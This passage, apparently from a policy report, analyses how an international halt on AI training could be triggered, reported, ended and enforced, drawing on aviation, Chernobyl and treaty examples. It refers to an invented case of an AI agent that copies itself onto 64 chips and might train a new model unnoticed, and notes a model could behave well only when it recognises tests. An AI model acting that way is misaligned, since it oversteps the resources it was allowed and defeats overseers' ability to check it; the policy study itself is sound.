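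The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a temporary stop can outlast its original purpose. One of the aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the new model's second fatal crash within five months. China grounded its fleet the next day. The United States, where Boeing is based, waited until 13 March, after most other major regulators had acted. American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again after 20 months, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

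The early grounding was right, because the two crashes did share a cause. But each government decided separately when its airlines would resume flights, and grounding an airliner in one country does not give another country a military advantage. Under a halt agreement, a state that resumed training months before its rival could gain a large lead. The parties would therefore have to resume together, and the slowest government could keep everyone waiting unless the halt expired automatically.

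### Keeping states willing to report

The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. AI incidents produce no fallout for other countries to detect. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI wrote to it. If reporting an incident led to a halt, developers and governments would have a reason not to report.

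Let H be a state's loss from the halt that follows an alert, q the chance that others discover a hidden incident, and P the extra penalty for hiding it. A state that reports the incident loses H, while a state that hides it loses q × (H + P) on average. A state therefore loses less by reporting only if P is greater than H × (1 − q) / q.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty needed if reporting brings a 6-day halt | Penalty needed if reporting brings a 30-day halt |
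|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 days | 30 days |
| 20% | 24 days | 120 days |
| 5% | 114 days | 570 days |

The table expresses each penalty as days of halted training and leaves out embarrassment and lost secrets, which would make hiding an incident even more attractive. If outsiders rarely discover incidents, no government is likely to accept a penalty large enough to make reporting worthwhile when it leads to a month's halt. Reducing what a state loses by reporting is more realistic than huge penalties, and better protection for whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery.

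American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for it. An AI agreement could likewise promise that a prompt alert would never count as a breach, and that a state would start with a narrower halt if it reported its own incident than if someone else exposed it. It couldn't promise a reporting state complete immunity from a halt, because reporting an incident doesn't make the agent less dangerous.

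One advantage of the American-Chinese channel is that an alert does not trigger a halt. A government that reports an incident risks little more than embarrassment, so the two governments could build up a record of incidents and get used to explaining them. If a later agreement made every alert trigger a halt, they might stop sending alerts. It would be safer to keep alerts free of automatic consequences and require a separate request to start an interim halt. A government that sent an alert would still risk its rival using the information to make such a request.

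### Ending the halt

A halt can end because examiners confirm a benign explanation, because it expires, or because the parties agree that the danger has passed. The last condition is the hardest to define. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

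The paper concerns a cap on training compute that applies from the first day, but its analysis also helps with a halt that follows an incident. It rates possible conditions for easing limits on criteria including how accurately each condition would track the real danger and how easily the parties could verify it. The last column below applies the conditions to an agent incident.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Problem after an agent incident |
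|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | The date arrives whether or not anyone has found the cause |
| No further AI incidents | Medium | High | States can hide incidents, and a state that wants the halt to continue can stage one |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Examiners have to agree that a fix works |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Negotiations would take far longer than a short halt |

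The paper treats the absence of incidents as weak evidence, because models that behave well under the limits might not be safe without them. Research progress would be more convincing but is harder to specify. In one of its examples, a contest paid testers to try to make a model produce harmful output. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty body that had accepted the first result would have lifted the halt too early.

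To end a halt over one incident, examiners could require only that the developer explain the cause, fix it, and show that the behaviour no longer occurs in re-runs. If the behaviour never occurs in n independent re-runs, examiners can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, they would need about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

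For the nine-hour copy, examiners would let the job finish and check whether the second copy gave up its 64 chips. Three hundred runs of nine hours each would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at 2025 prices, counting only the second copy's chips. With 1,600 chips, examiners could do 25 runs at a time and finish in four and a half days, within a six-day interim halt. If the model recognises the re-runs as a test, though, even 3,000 clean runs may show only that it behaves well when watched.

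The host state's developer holds the model and the training records, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence that the condition for ending the halt is met. But if the developer had to prove that its agents would never seek power, the halt might never end, since nobody can prove this about any current model. A fairer rule would require the developer to complete an agreed list of tests. After that, anyone who wanted the halt to continue would have to give a reason.

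What happens by default if the parties disagree matters as much at the end of a halt as at the start. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Permanently easing its limits requires consensus between the superpowers, so either could keep them in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* sets out an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for easing the limits, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it, so a party that wants the restrictions to continue has to persuade the others.

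The five-year limit might make a treaty easier to sign, but developers who expect the halt to end can spend those years preparing to race. Decades of restrictions may suit a treaty based on the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they are hard to justify for a halt that began with one ambiguous incident. Expiry seems the better default for such a halt.

### When the process fails

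A state that believes a halt is false may try to leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the signatories would need to be able to respond if a state outside the agreement built one. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state has to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them to places that the Council approves.

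Both periods are longer than a thirty-day interim halt, so a state could not lawfully escape the halt by withdrawing. But under MIRI's terms, a host state that wanted to leave over a long false halt would have to give up most of its AI industry first. It would more likely resume training in open breach of the agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, while the IAEA was pressing it for an inspection. It suspended the withdrawal before it took effect, then left in 2003, and neither the notice period nor later sanctions stopped it from building nuclear weapons.

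Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to prevent a state from leaving. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side shut them down permanently, or use chips that stop working unless several parties keep approving them. These measures would make a justified halt much easier to enforce, but they would also let a government that had misread an incident shut down its rival's data centres before anyone had checked the evidence.

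**Protective Actions.** MIRI's draft makes Protective Actions, such as sabotage of AI projects or strikes on them, a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain its purpose publicly, identify its targets and state the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it.

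Scher and colleagues argue that writing the threat into the treaty makes it a clearer deterrent and allows limits on its use. That argument is reasonable for a secret training project, where inspectors may be able to find the chips, but weaker for a dispute over an ambiguous event. The draft requires only "credible evidence", which could mean a probability as low as 10%. If states acted whenever the evidence barely reached that level, they would be wrong about nine times in ten. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been destroyed would also be unlikely to honour a promise not to retaliate, especially if it knew the accusation was false.

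Force can also destroy the evidence. After the strikes on Iran in 2025, the IAEA knew less about the country's uranium than before. A strike on a data centre could destroy the logs and the only copy of the model that might have shown whether the accusation was true.

An agent incident would not normally justify Protective Actions, but it could under the draft treaty's presumption that unauthorised development is aimed at superintelligence. Suppose the agent in the invented case had used its 64 chips to train a new model instead of processing data, and nobody had noticed for two days. The run would have passed 10^22 operations, above which training needs approval. The presumption would then make the agent's unauthorised act look like a secret government project, and the complaining state could claim a legal basis for attacking it.
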